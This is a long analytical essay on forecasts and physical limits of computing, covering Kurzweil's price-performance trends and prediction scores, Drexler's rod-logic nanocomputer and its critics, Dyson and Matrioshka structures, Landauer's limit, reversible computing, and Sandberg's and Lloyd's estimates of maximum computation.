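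Part of the argument has been about the meaning of "exponential". The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 and 2003 that computing had not followed exponential trends. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, neither the quarter-MIPS machine he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, nor his new 1,000-MIPS computer could have existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* points out that Tuomi had never called progress linear. He used "exponential" strictly, for growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Kurzweil's two machines show that growth was enormous, but not whether its rate was constant, rising or falling, because an exponential curve can pass through any two such points.

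Kurzweil's defenders answer that a few years of data can mislead because each technology has its own S-curve. Data from only the era of graphics chips may show that curve flattening and miss the technology that comes next. One defence from 2023 added a new graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and found it still on the century-long trend. The card gave about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula gives for that year. It looked close to the trend because the chart's logarithmic scale runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁶, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up less than a tenth of the height.

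The same defence contrasted two forecasts for 2030. Ordinary exponential growth would make computing about ten times cheaper than in 2023, and accelerating growth about a thousand times cheaper. At a steady yearly rate, the first would bring a 2.5-fold gain by late 2025 and the second a 15-fold gain. Epoch AI's figure is 2.5, which matches the first forecast. A new technology could still appear before 2030, but nothing in the data so far suggests the faster growth.

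### Kurzweil's straight line

In 2001 Kurzweil said that his 49 machines did not make a straight line, and he called that surprising. By 2024 he was describing the trend as straight. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) plots computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale and calls the result a "roughly straight line". In a Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "absolutely straight". In *AI escape velocity*, he told investors at Bessemer that growth had been the same every year for 80 years.

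The change is partly because the new chart starts later than the old one. It leaves out machines built before 1939, to compare only programmable computers, and so drops many of the years when growth was slowest. The new chart runs from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to about 130 billion in 2023, an increase of about 19 quadrillion times, or a doubling every 19 months on average.

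The recent part of the trend is slightly steeper. When Kurzweil wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, which fits his statement that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. This is well above the rate Epoch AI finds for the average dollar, because he plots the best machine of each period. But his old formula implies a much larger gain of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023.

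Kurzweil's later dates change considerably if the doubling time is held constant. If computing power per dollar started at his own figure for 2023 and doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2033 and 2 × 10²⁶ in about 2077. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil has since mentioned an Nvidia chip that performs half a trillion calculations per second. If that figure is also per dollar, like the figures around it, $1,000 buys a fortieth of the computing power he estimated for a human brain in 2001.

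Kurzweil nevertheless keeps 2045 as the date of the Singularity, the point at which he expects people to merge with AI and expand their intelligence millions of times over. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date in 2005:

- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
- People will spend at least $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.
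- Each year's new computers will therefore be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together, which Kurzweil took to be enough for a profound change.

If the straight line continued to 2045, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and a trillion dollars would buy about 100 times the power of all human brains. That is ten million times less than the billionfold threshold in Kurzweil's argument. To keep the date, he would have to lower the threshold. He has room to do so because, as AI Impacts observes, he never explained why the change should come at a billion times rather than much earlier. Without that explanation, the date never really followed from the calculation.

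*Halfway to the Singularity* also estimates that $1,000 might buy at most 10¹⁹ operations per second by 2045, and considers 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ much more likely. The lower range seems too pessimistic, because the RTX 5070 already reaches 10¹⁵ in 4-bit arithmetic. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, $1,000 would buy more than 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations per second by 2045. The essay notes that the 2024 book avoids numerical forecasts of price-performance, so the new line will be harder to check than the old formula.

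Kurzweil's forecasts for AI have held up better than those for hardware. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a person by text and try to tell them apart. Many experts then thought this would take a century. He told Science Friday that he got the date from his chart by estimating that human abilities would need about a trillion calculations per second. If he meant a trillion per dollar, which would fit the rest of his chart, that is 10¹⁵ for $1,000, a twentieth of his 2001 figure for a brain. So even if his AI forecast comes true, that would not confirm the figure he started with.

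### Scoring his predictions

Defenders of Kurzweil's forecasts often cite a success rate of 86%, which comes from his own assessment. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 of 147 predictions correct and another 12 "essentially correct", which supporters explain as a year or two late. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another count, in which he rated 102 of 108 predictions, or 94%, as correct or essentially correct.

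Others have rated his predictions as much less accurate. The critic of his curve-fitting checked a Wikipedia list of them and found only 7% accurate. An article repeating the 86% figure had cited that list, but the 86% came from a different one, so the gap is not purely a disagreement about how to grade predictions.

*Halfway to the Singularity* reports how volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum, assessed two larger sets of predictions from the 1999 book. In 2012 they judged 42% of 172 predictions for 2009 true, 46% false and the rest too vague. In 2020 they judged 24% of 105 predictions for 2019 true and 67% false. Many of the predictions for 2009 that were judged false in 2012 had come true by 2020, so Kurzweil often foresaw the right changes but expected them too soon.

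Kurzweil's score also depends on how the marker treats predictions with several parts. One marker gave him 10% to 20% on predictions for which a more lenient marker had given him over half, mainly because the stricter one required every part to be right. The lenient score is more useful for judging whether Kurzweil foresaw portable computers, and the strict score for deciding whether to plan a product around his full description of them.

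Most of these predictions concern schools, medicine, work and everyday devices, so their overall score is weak evidence about the price of computing. One of the volunteers noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software.

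## Drexler's computer the size of a sugar cube

In 1992 Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published a design for a computer that nobody knew how to make, and calculated how fast it would run. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil got their dates by extrapolating from the record of machines already built, but Drexler had no such record for his design.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that people who could design protein molecules could build molecular machines from them, and that these machines could position reactive molecules with atomic precision. He thought this could lead to great advances in computers. Montemerlo, Love and colleagues (1996), in *Technologies and Designs for Electronic Nanocomputers*, credit his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) with popularising the word "nanotechnology". Drexler made the technical case in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery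 and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992).

### Logic from sliding rods

Drexler's computer performs logic with sliding rods instead of electronics. The rods are about a nanometre wide, or roughly ten atoms, and move back and forth in a solid housing. Two rods cross at right angles, and both have knobs. The first rod's knob either blocks the second rod or leaves it free to slide, depending on the first rod's position.

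Rods that can block one another are enough to perform logic. A rod that has moved forward stands for 1, and a rod that has stayed back stands for 0. Suppose an output rod crosses two input rods, and either input rod blocks it with a knob by moving forward. When the computer's clock mechanism pulls on the output rod, the rod moves only if both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit. The same is true of NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) illustrates a rod version of NAND that takes up about 16 cubic nanometres.

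A rod takes about 0.1 nanoseconds to switch. Freitas expected electronic devices of similar size to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, because electrons are far lighter than atoms and mechanical signals travel only at the speed of sound. Drexler chose rods anyway because he could calculate how they would behave. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), Drexler was wary of electronics at this scale because quantum effects make it hard to model.

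### A trillion processors and their heat

Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers, which store bits. The table multiplies Freitas's figures for one processor by a trillion and counts each operation as one instruction.

| | One processor | A trillion processors |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10⁹ | 10²¹ |
| Volume | A cube 400 nanometres wide | 0.064 cubic centimetres |
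| Mass | 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms | 0.1 grams |
| Heat given off | 60 nanowatts | 60 kilowatts |

The processors fill only about a sixteenth of a cubic centimetre. A cube filled with them would run sixteen times as fast, but it would give off nearly a megawatt of heat. *Nanosystems* claims that a cooling system could remove about 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre, so heat, not lack of space, limits the computer to about 10²¹ instructions per second.

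The book's opening list of capabilities, which Rintamaki quotes, fits this reading. It includes computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, cooling for systems of 10⁵ watts, and computers of 10¹⁵ MIPS, or 10²¹ instructions per second. The third figure is the product of the first two. Rintamaki could not find an explicit calculation of the first figure in the book, but Freitas's figures give almost the same value, 1.7 × 10¹⁶.

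Bostrom describes the computer as the size of a sugar cube "excluding cooling and power supply", which would make up most of the machine. The cube would draw sixty kilowatts, about as much as a hundred RTX 5090 graphics cards. Without cooling, that much power would heat even a cube of solid diamond by 1,000 degrees in about a tenth of a second.

Drexler's cooling system pumps coolant through channels that branch like blood vessels. The coolant is pentane, a light liquid hydrocarbon, mixed with tiny packages of ice that make up 40% of the volume. As the ice melts, each cubic metre of coolant absorbs 120 million joules. Removing 60 kilowatts therefore takes half a litre of coolant every second, which is 500 times the volume of the cube. Freitas puts the flow at close to the speed of sound. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, a list of cooling methods, rates this system at 10 kilowatts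 per square centimetre. Over the cube's six faces, that comes to exactly the 60 kilowatts it must remove, with no margin.

A refrigerator outside the cube then has to freeze the ice again. With present equipment, it would be at least the size of a wardrobe, although the technology that made the cube might shrink the refrigerator too. Even so, the machine would be very efficient. If Colossus 2 draws about a gigawatt at its full rated speed, it needs over 300 megawatts for each 10²¹ operations per second, more than 5,000 times as much as the cube.

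The heat estimate depends on friction that nobody has measured. Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*, estimated that rod logic loses about 10⁻²¹ joules per gate operation. Freitas's figure, from Drexler's later analysis, is about 75 times lower. At that rate, the gates account for 13 of each processor's 60 nanowatts, and much of the rest comes from the registers, because erasing a bit dissipates a minimum amount of energy. At the 1989 rate, the gates in a trillion processors would give off a megawatt, and the cooling system could support only a tenth as many processors.

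### A lower bound without a factory

Drexler wanted to show that known physics allows at least this much computing in a small space, not to predict that anyone would choose to build computers from rods. He therefore preferred parts he could analyse to parts that might perform better. When he was unsure whether a design would work, he tried to err on the side of rejecting it. If a slow mechanical computer can reach 10²¹ instructions per second, the best possible computer of that size must be at least as fast, and Bostrom uses the figure as a lower bound in this sense.

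Drexler's cautious estimate may still be too high. Rintamaki reports that later studies of nanomechanical computing found more sources of friction than Drexler had accounted for. He also repeats a criticism by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Drexler assumed failures would be fast and easy to detect, when some could be slow and hidden. Rintamaki still thinks a compact computer of 10²¹ instructions per second should be possible, but doubts that it would replace electronics.

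Drexler also had no worked-out way to build the computer. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* works backwards from the finished factory through simpler stages, ending with small building blocks that assemble in liquid. It discusses what would determine the development time, but only sketches possible paths.

One processor contains about five billion atoms if it is mostly carbon. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler expects a molecular device to perform a million assembly operations per second. A single device placing one atom at a time would therefore finish a processor in under an hour and a half, but would need about 160 million years to make the trillion processors in the cube. Drexler's solution was to have machines build more machines. Great numbers of them would then work in parallel on small blocks that larger machines would join together, so the cube depends on an entire manufacturing industry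 that does not exist.

### Smalley, Jones and the National Academies

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In a 2001 Scientific American article, Smalley argued that machines could not assemble molecules in the way Drexler proposed. Controlling a reaction would mean controlling about ten atoms at once, and there would be no room for that many manipulators, a problem he called "fat fingers". The atoms would also stick to the manipulator and would not come off, which he called "sticky fingers".

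According to Rintamaki, Drexler agreed on the first point that ten manipulator atoms would not fit, but said that about three would be enough. He answered the second point by citing experiments in which researchers had already placed single atoms. The two men argued in print until 2003. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler complaining in that debate that a "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility was holding back American research.

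Smalley's objections are about how the computer would be built. They give no reason to doubt that the rods would compute correctly once assembled. But Bostrom needs computers that a future civilisation could run, so a machine that nobody can ever make is no use to him.

Drexler's experimental evidence was also weaker than it sounds, because moving a loosely held atom across cold metal is much easier than forming the strong carbon bonds that his rods require. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, wrote around 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the assembly steps described in *Nanosystems*.

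Moriarty was commenting on a blog post by the physicist Richard Jones, whose objections apply more directly to the computer. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones found no obvious errors in the book and did not think its proposals broke any physical law. But he thought Drexler's supporters seriously underestimated the strong attraction between surfaces at the nanoscale and the constant random motion caused by heat. In a rod computer, the attraction could make a rod stick when it should slide, and the motion could shake a knob out of position when it should be blocking.

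Drexler had considered these problems in *Nanosystems*, which has a chapter on how far heat displaces small parts and another on how moving parts lose energy, and which estimates error rates for the gates. Rintamaki thinks Drexler already answered Jones's objections there, but he raises a related one, that Drexler relies too much on formulas for bulk materials, which break down at this scale. Calculations alone are unlikely to settle this. Jones also observed that many vital components in the book remained "black boxes", with no worked-out design.

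Drexler compared the sceptics to someone in 1940 who rejects measurements of uranium fission because a million-fold gain in explosive power sounds absurd. The comparison is a reasonable reply to anyone who dismisses the sugar-cube computer just because 10²¹ is a large number. It doesn't answer Jones, because physicists had measured fission by 1940, while Drexler had only calculated how his rods would behave.

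A committee of the US National Academies considered the question in 2006 as part of a review of the government's nanotechnology programme, and sided with neither camp. It accepted that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates or energy efficiency, or say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The heat estimate for the sugar cube rests on the same kind of untested calculation, so 10²¹ is a less secure lower bound than Bostrom's wording suggests.

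### A computer of links and joints

Some of Drexler's allies have since replaced the sliding rods. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, use only stiff bars and the pivots that connect them. They build everything from two mechanisms:

- A lock consists of two hinged parallelograms that share a connecting bar. Either parallelogram can lean over to represent a 1. Once one leans, it tilts the shared bar, and the other can no longer move. Both can be at 0, or either one at 1, but never both.
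- A balance is a bar with a pivot at each end and one in the middle. If a lock holds one end still, a push on the middle moves the other end.

The input first sets the locks. The clock then pushes the balance, and whichever end is free moves. Merkle and colleagues show how to combine these parts into a NAND gate, a circuit that adds two bits and outputs the carry, and a simple memory, which together are enough to build a general-purpose computer.

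The main attraction is lower friction, because almost nothing slides. At the molecular scale, each pivot could turn on single chemical bonds. *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) finds the friction of such pivots so low that a direct simulation would have to run for a very long time to measure it. Nobody can yet make these machines, so the finding can't be checked by experiment. Merkle and colleagues report that, in simulations, a molecular version would use far less energy than electronic computers, but they had not built a working system at any size. CBN Nano Technologies received a US patent, *Mechanical computing systems*, on the designs in 2019.

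### What experimenters have built

Experimenters have made a few very small mechanical devices that compute or store data. In 1996 a team at IBM in Zurich slid buckminsterfullerene molecules along a copper surface as the beads of an abacus. That year another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across, worked it with the tip of a microscope, and noted that it resembled one of Drexler's gates. In 2002 Don Eigler and colleagues at IBM arranged carbon monoxide molecules so that they knocked one another along like dominoes and performed logic. Their paper cited *Nanosystems*. But each cascade ran only once before someone had to reset it molecule by molecule, while Drexler's gates are meant to run a billion times a second.

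Progress in assembling things from atoms has been slow. Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled out "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. Rintamaki calls the 2003 experiment one of the most important in the field because he thinks it showed that Drexler's kind of mechanical assembly was possible. He lists five milestones toward molecular manufacturing: placing atoms mechanically, building a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. Researchers had reached only the first when he wrote in 2024. His own first goal was to repeat the 2003 experiment within three months, which he called extremely ambitious.

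Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) collects proposals from a workshop of people who still pursue the idea and illustrates each machine with an animation. As of December 2026, no working processor built to either Drexler's or Merkle's design is publicly known.

The first step Drexler proposed in 1981, designing new proteins, has gone much better. Scientists can now do this, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing it by computer. Nobody has yet used designed proteins to build a factory for diamond-like parts, and Jones had singled out the move from soft materials to hard ones as unclear.

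Ordinary chips have since come closer to Drexler's design. The 1996 review by Montemerlo and colleagues reported projections that transistors would stop working usefully once their smallest features shrank below 100 nanometres, but manufacturers have since made them much smaller. By Rintamaki's rough estimate, a logic gate on a 2024 chip occupies a cube 24 nanometres wide, about 860 times the volume of Drexler's. It switches faster than Drexler's gate but uses about a thousand times the energy limit he set.

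### The dates

Drexler's calculation doesn't depend on a date, but its supporters sometimes gave one. The summary of his 1981 paper says only that a path exists and that this matters for the present. In *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), Merkle wrote that the ability to make products molecule by molecule, including computer parts, "probably lies a few decades away". Nearly three decades later, researchers are still at the first of Rintamaki's five milestones. Merkle's forecast is too vague to have failed, but it doesn't look likely to come true soon unless progress suddenly speeds up.

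Around 2004 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, made a bolder forecast. It said a molecular fabricator could plausibly exist within a decade, and perhaps sooner. Jones thought this highly implausible even if scientists had already understood all the underlying science, and no such fabricator was built in that time.

Supporters blame the delay partly on a lack of money. The United States launched a multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology programme in 2001, but by Rintamaki's account almost all of its funding went to the kind of small-scale chemistry that Smalley favoured, and nobody funded the development plan that Drexler published in 2007. Moriarty did win British public grants to test mechanical assembly. The lack of money partly excuses the delay, since few people tried to build what Drexler described. It doesn't excuse the forecast dates, because predicting when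 a machine will exist includes predicting that somebody will pay for it.

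## Computers the size of planets and stars, and the limits set by physics

Drexler's sugar-cube-sized computer would draw about 60 kilowatts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to power 6.7 × 10²¹ such computers. Several people have designed computers that would use a large part of that output. The idea of capturing all of a star's output came from a physicist and originally had nothing to do with computers.

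### Dyson's shell

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson proposed a way to find alien civilisations that send no radio signals. He expected population growth to drive any long-lived industrial species to use all the light of its star. The energy would have to leave as waste heat, so he suggested looking for objects the size of the Earth's orbit that glow in the infrared.

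To show that the idea was not absurd, Dyson worked through the figures for our own solar system:

- Growth of 1% a year would multiply population and industry a trillion times in about 3,000 years.
- Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick. That is enough for living space and the machinery to collect sunlight.

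Dyson wrote that this may have happened elsewhere, but he did not argue that it would happen here. In a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he called the sphere "a little joke".

Dyson had used the word "shell", and many readers pictured a solid one. Slides from the SETI Institute (2018) explain that he meant a swarm of separate objects, and that a rigid shell would be unstable. The star's gravity pulls equally on all sides of a uniform shell, so if a meteor nudged the shell, nothing would push it back into place and it could drift into the star. According to a calculation in the reader's notes published with Dyson's paper, the shell would also have to bear over 20 times the pressure that perfect chemical bonds can withstand. A swarm avoids both problems because each object follows its own orbit.

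The slides also mention a "bootstrap problem", which is that the builders would have the Sun's full power only once they had finished. With just the 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth's surface, dismantling Jupiter would take about three trillion years. They would have to start with something much smaller and use the power from the first collectors to build more.

### Bradbury's nested shells

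Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka brain turns Dyson's swarm into a computer. The innermost shell absorbs sunlight, computes with some of the energy, and gives off heat at a lower temperature. Each shell farther out runs on heat from the shell inside it and gives off cooler heat, until the heat is too cool to be worth using.

The main alternative was a "Jupiter brain", a solid computer as big as a planet. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called the idea obsolete. He argued that something the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. To radiate the Sun's full output of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, Jupiter's surface would have to be at about 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's.

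### Where 10⁴² comes from

A computer's speed is its operations per joule of energy multiplied by the joules it receives each second. Drexler's processors would perform roughly 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. Multiplying by the Sun's output of 4 × 10²⁶ joules per second gives 4 × 10⁴² instructions per second, which agrees with Bradbury's rough estimate of 10⁴².

Bostrom cites that estimate for a computer with the mass of a large planet, but the figure is set by the power supply. The 60 kilowatts used by the sugar-cube-sized computer runs only 0.1 grams of processors, so the whole Sun could run about 7 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of them, roughly the mass of an asteroid 80 kilometres across. Processors with the mass of Jupiter could in principle perform 2 × 10⁵² instructions per second, but they would need the power of three billion Suns. Most of a planet's mass would have to go into collectors, radiators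 and structure. Bostrom's wording is therefore reasonable for a planet's mass spread out around a star, but wrong for a solid planet.

The same multiplication works for existing hardware. In the table, Colossus 2 draws about a gigawatt, and the graphics card's figures exclude the rest of the computer.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Operations per second on the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|
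| TaihuLight supercomputer, 64-bit | 6 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10³⁷ |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit | 3 × 10¹² | 10³⁹ |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit, skipping some zeros | 5.8 × 10¹² | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| Drexler's processors, calculated | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁴² |

*Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017), a short paper in an undergraduate physics journal, uses the efficiency of TaihuLight and, after allowing for losses in the solar cells, calculates 1.1 × 10³⁶ operations per second. AI hardware from 2026 would perform hundreds of times as many operations per second, though on much shorter numbers. Drexler's processors would perform at least 1,700 times as many as the AI hardware.

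Eddison and colleagues also concluded that the solar system has too little material, because they assumed eleven solid shells, each a metre thick, which in iron would weigh six times as much as Jupiter. The shells need not be that thick. Collectors surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance would weigh slightly less than Mercury in total if each square metre weighed one kilogram.

### The cost of erasing a bit

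The figure of 10⁴² depends on the efficiency of a processor that nobody has built. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a limit that applies to any processor. A bit may be 0 or 1 before a computer erases it, but it is always 0 afterwards. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the difference has to survive somewhere. If it isn't in another bit, it must be in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

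Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the same limit in older units. A computer at that temperature using the Sun's full output could erase 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

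That is 35,000 times the 4 × 10⁴² instructions above, but an ordinary instruction erases many bits in the processor's gates. Drexler's processor has a million gates and uses enough energy per instruction for about 20,000 erasures, so there may not be much waste left to remove. Colossus 2, by contrast, uses enough energy for over 100 million erasures per 8-bit operation. According to Centauri Dreams, Laughlin and Adams, the astrophysicists behind the "black clouds" above, likewise calculated that computers could become more than ten million times as efficient.

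Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but a swarm's collectors stay cool only if they are far from the star, where signals take longer to cross the swarm. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, his study of "Jupiter brains", Sandberg (1999) calculated that the single shell able to erase the most bits would be at 6 kelvin and 629 light-hours from the Sun. He dismissed it as far too large to be practical.

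### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output always determines the input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of the other three pairs of inputs, so the information about which pair it was is lost.

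A Toffoli gate avoids the loss by having three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

Saving every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how a computer could do any calculation reversibly. It calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. This takes more steps and somewhat more memory.

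A reversible computer can in principle recover the energy it uses for each operation. In practice it always loses some, but it loses less when it runs more slowly. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post, Sandberg assumes that a reversible computer running at 3% of full speed gives off only a thousandth of the heat. Such a computer still has to erase some information. Correcting an error erases information because it turns several possible faulty states into one correct state. The computer also can't undo its records of unpredictable events in the outside world, so it has to erase them when it runs out of memory.

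In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing-list exchange from December 1999, Jeff Davis asked whether superconducting circuits would let a giant computer run with almost no waste heat. Superconductors would remove electrical resistance, but erasing a bit would still release at least kT ln 2 of heat. The computer would also need reversible logic to avoid most of that heat.

### Sandberg's planet and swarm

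Sandberg's 1999 study includes rough designs for three giant computers. Two of them are Zeus, which is the size of a planet, and Uranos, which is spread around a star. The table uses his dimensions but corrects several totals that don't follow from them.

| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Sphere of diamond-like carbon, radius 9,000 km | Swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun |
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg, 1.8 Earths | Up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg |
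| Temperature | 4 kelvin | 395 kelvin |
| Power | 10¹⁰ watts, from fusion reactors | 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, 30% of the Sun's output |
| Bits erased per second, at most | 2.6 × 10³² | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Operations per second | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Average signal delay across it | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes |

Zeus is nearly as large as its material allows, because a diamond sphere with a radius above about 9,760 kilometres would collapse under its own weight. Its processors sit in nodes 0.3 millimetres wide. Each node switches in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), the time light takes to cross it. A node can switch about 40 billion times while a signal crosses the planet. Sandberg suggests that a mind of this size would need many layers, with fast local parts handling most of the work and slower ones coordinating them, much as in a human brain.

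Wiring takes up over 99.9% of Zeus's volume. Sandberg gives each node about 100 links, mostly to its neighbours. Only 1% are long-distance, but these take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The processors and memory form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface, and optical connections fill the interior. In a larger version, wiring would take up an even greater share, because the number of links grows with the number of nodes and each link also gets longer.

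This result depends on guesses about the share of long links and their width. Sandberg assumed each link was about 100 nanometres wide, which is already less than the wavelength of visible light. Links a tenth as wide would still fill 96% of the planet.

Sandberg gives Zeus's speed as up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, based on 5 × 10³⁷ nodes. But the layer he describes has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. At a trillion operations per second each, these would give the total of 5 × 10⁴⁰ in the table. He notes that each node could hold a cluster of processors, perhaps making Zeus up to a trillion times faster.

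Heat makes even the lower speed hard to reach. A planet at 4 kelvin can radiate only 10 gigawatts, about ten times what Colossus 2 draws. At 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second, only about one operation in 200 million could erase a bit within that limit. Heat from communication would count toward the same limit. If all the energy needed to send each bit became heat, each link could carry only about 70 bits per second. Sandberg expected most of that energy to be recoverable, but his design depends on almost perfect reversible computing.

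Uranos has far more power and doesn't need to be reversible, since it could erase about five bits per operation. But ordinary logic erases many more bits per operation, so the estimate of 6 × 10⁴⁵ operations per second also assumes processors close to the physical limit. Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² is much less demanding.

In his later post, Sandberg calculated how large a computer could be if it cooled only by radiating from its surface. As a computer gets larger, the volume that produces heat grows faster than the surface that sheds it. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly the power density of a current processor, the radius could be at most 29 centimetres, even if the computer ran just below the melting point of its material. At the power density of a human brain, the radius could be up to 2 kilometres. He concluded that computers the size of asteroids would be far easier to build than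 planet-sized ones, which would have to be reversible or consist mostly of storage.

Sandberg's third design, Chronos, is a ball of ultra-dense matter, made from a cluster of stars, that would perform 10⁸⁵ operations per second. He said nobody knows whether matter that dense can hold the stable structures a computer needs.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast one kilogram of matter could compute, whatever it was made of. To perform an operation, a physical system has to change from one state to another, distinguishable state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that this change takes at least πħ/2E seconds in a system with average energy E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

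The most energy a kilogram can supply is its whole mass-energy, E = mc², or 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules. The limit is then:

2 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶ / (π × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Dividing the computer into more processors doesn't change this total. With a million processors, each gets a millionth of the energy and runs at a millionth of the speed.

Lloyd wrote that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". By his calculations, the laptop would have to convert its matter into radiation to use all its energy. Its memory would then be at about 600 million kelvin, which he compared to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to control matter in that state. Removing the laptop's errors would also mean passing 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun, through the surface of a one-litre box, even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong.

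He also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute if each atomic nucleus stored a bit. With 10²⁵ nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, the kilogram would reach 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 300 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. So this more modest computer would also have to be almost perfectly reversible.

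### How long exponential growth could last

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that, by Lloyd's limit, Moore's law could not continue past 2250 with a doubling every 18 months. The date depends on the starting point and the doubling time. Reaching Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second from the RTX 5090's 32-bit speed would take 122 doublings, ending around 2209 at 18 months each or around 2270 at two years each. The paper concludes that the limits are too distant to affect forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

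*Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), by the Case Western Reserve University physicists Krauss and Starkman, calculates a limit on the energy an entire civilisation could collect for computing. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anything sent from here ever to reach them. Suppose a civilisation sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines can usefully collect from only an eighth of the volume within that distance, and the expansion reduces the returning radiation to an eighth of its original energy. The civilisation would receive about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in total.

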